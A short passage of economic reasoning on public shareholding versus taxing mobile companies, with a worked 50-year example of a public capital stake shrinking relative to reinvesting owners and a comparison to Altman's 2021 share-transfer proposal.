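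Shares are also a more reliable source of income than a yearly tax when companies can move. A company that relocates may escape the tax, but it still owes its shareholders their dividends, provided the new country's courts respect their rights. A haven might attract companies by promising not to enforce those rights. A single transfer of shares also discourages saving less than a permanent tax does, but only if investors believe the government won't do it again.

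Even a secure stake becomes a smaller share of all capital if its owners live on the returns while other owners reinvest most of theirs. Suppose the public receives 40% of all capital, all capital earns 20% a year, and the public spends half its returns while the other owners spend only a tenth. After 50 years, the public's capital has grown 117-fold but is only 2% of the total. Keeping the public's share at 40% would require the other owners to hand over about 2.7% of their shares every year, slightly more than Altman proposed in 2021.
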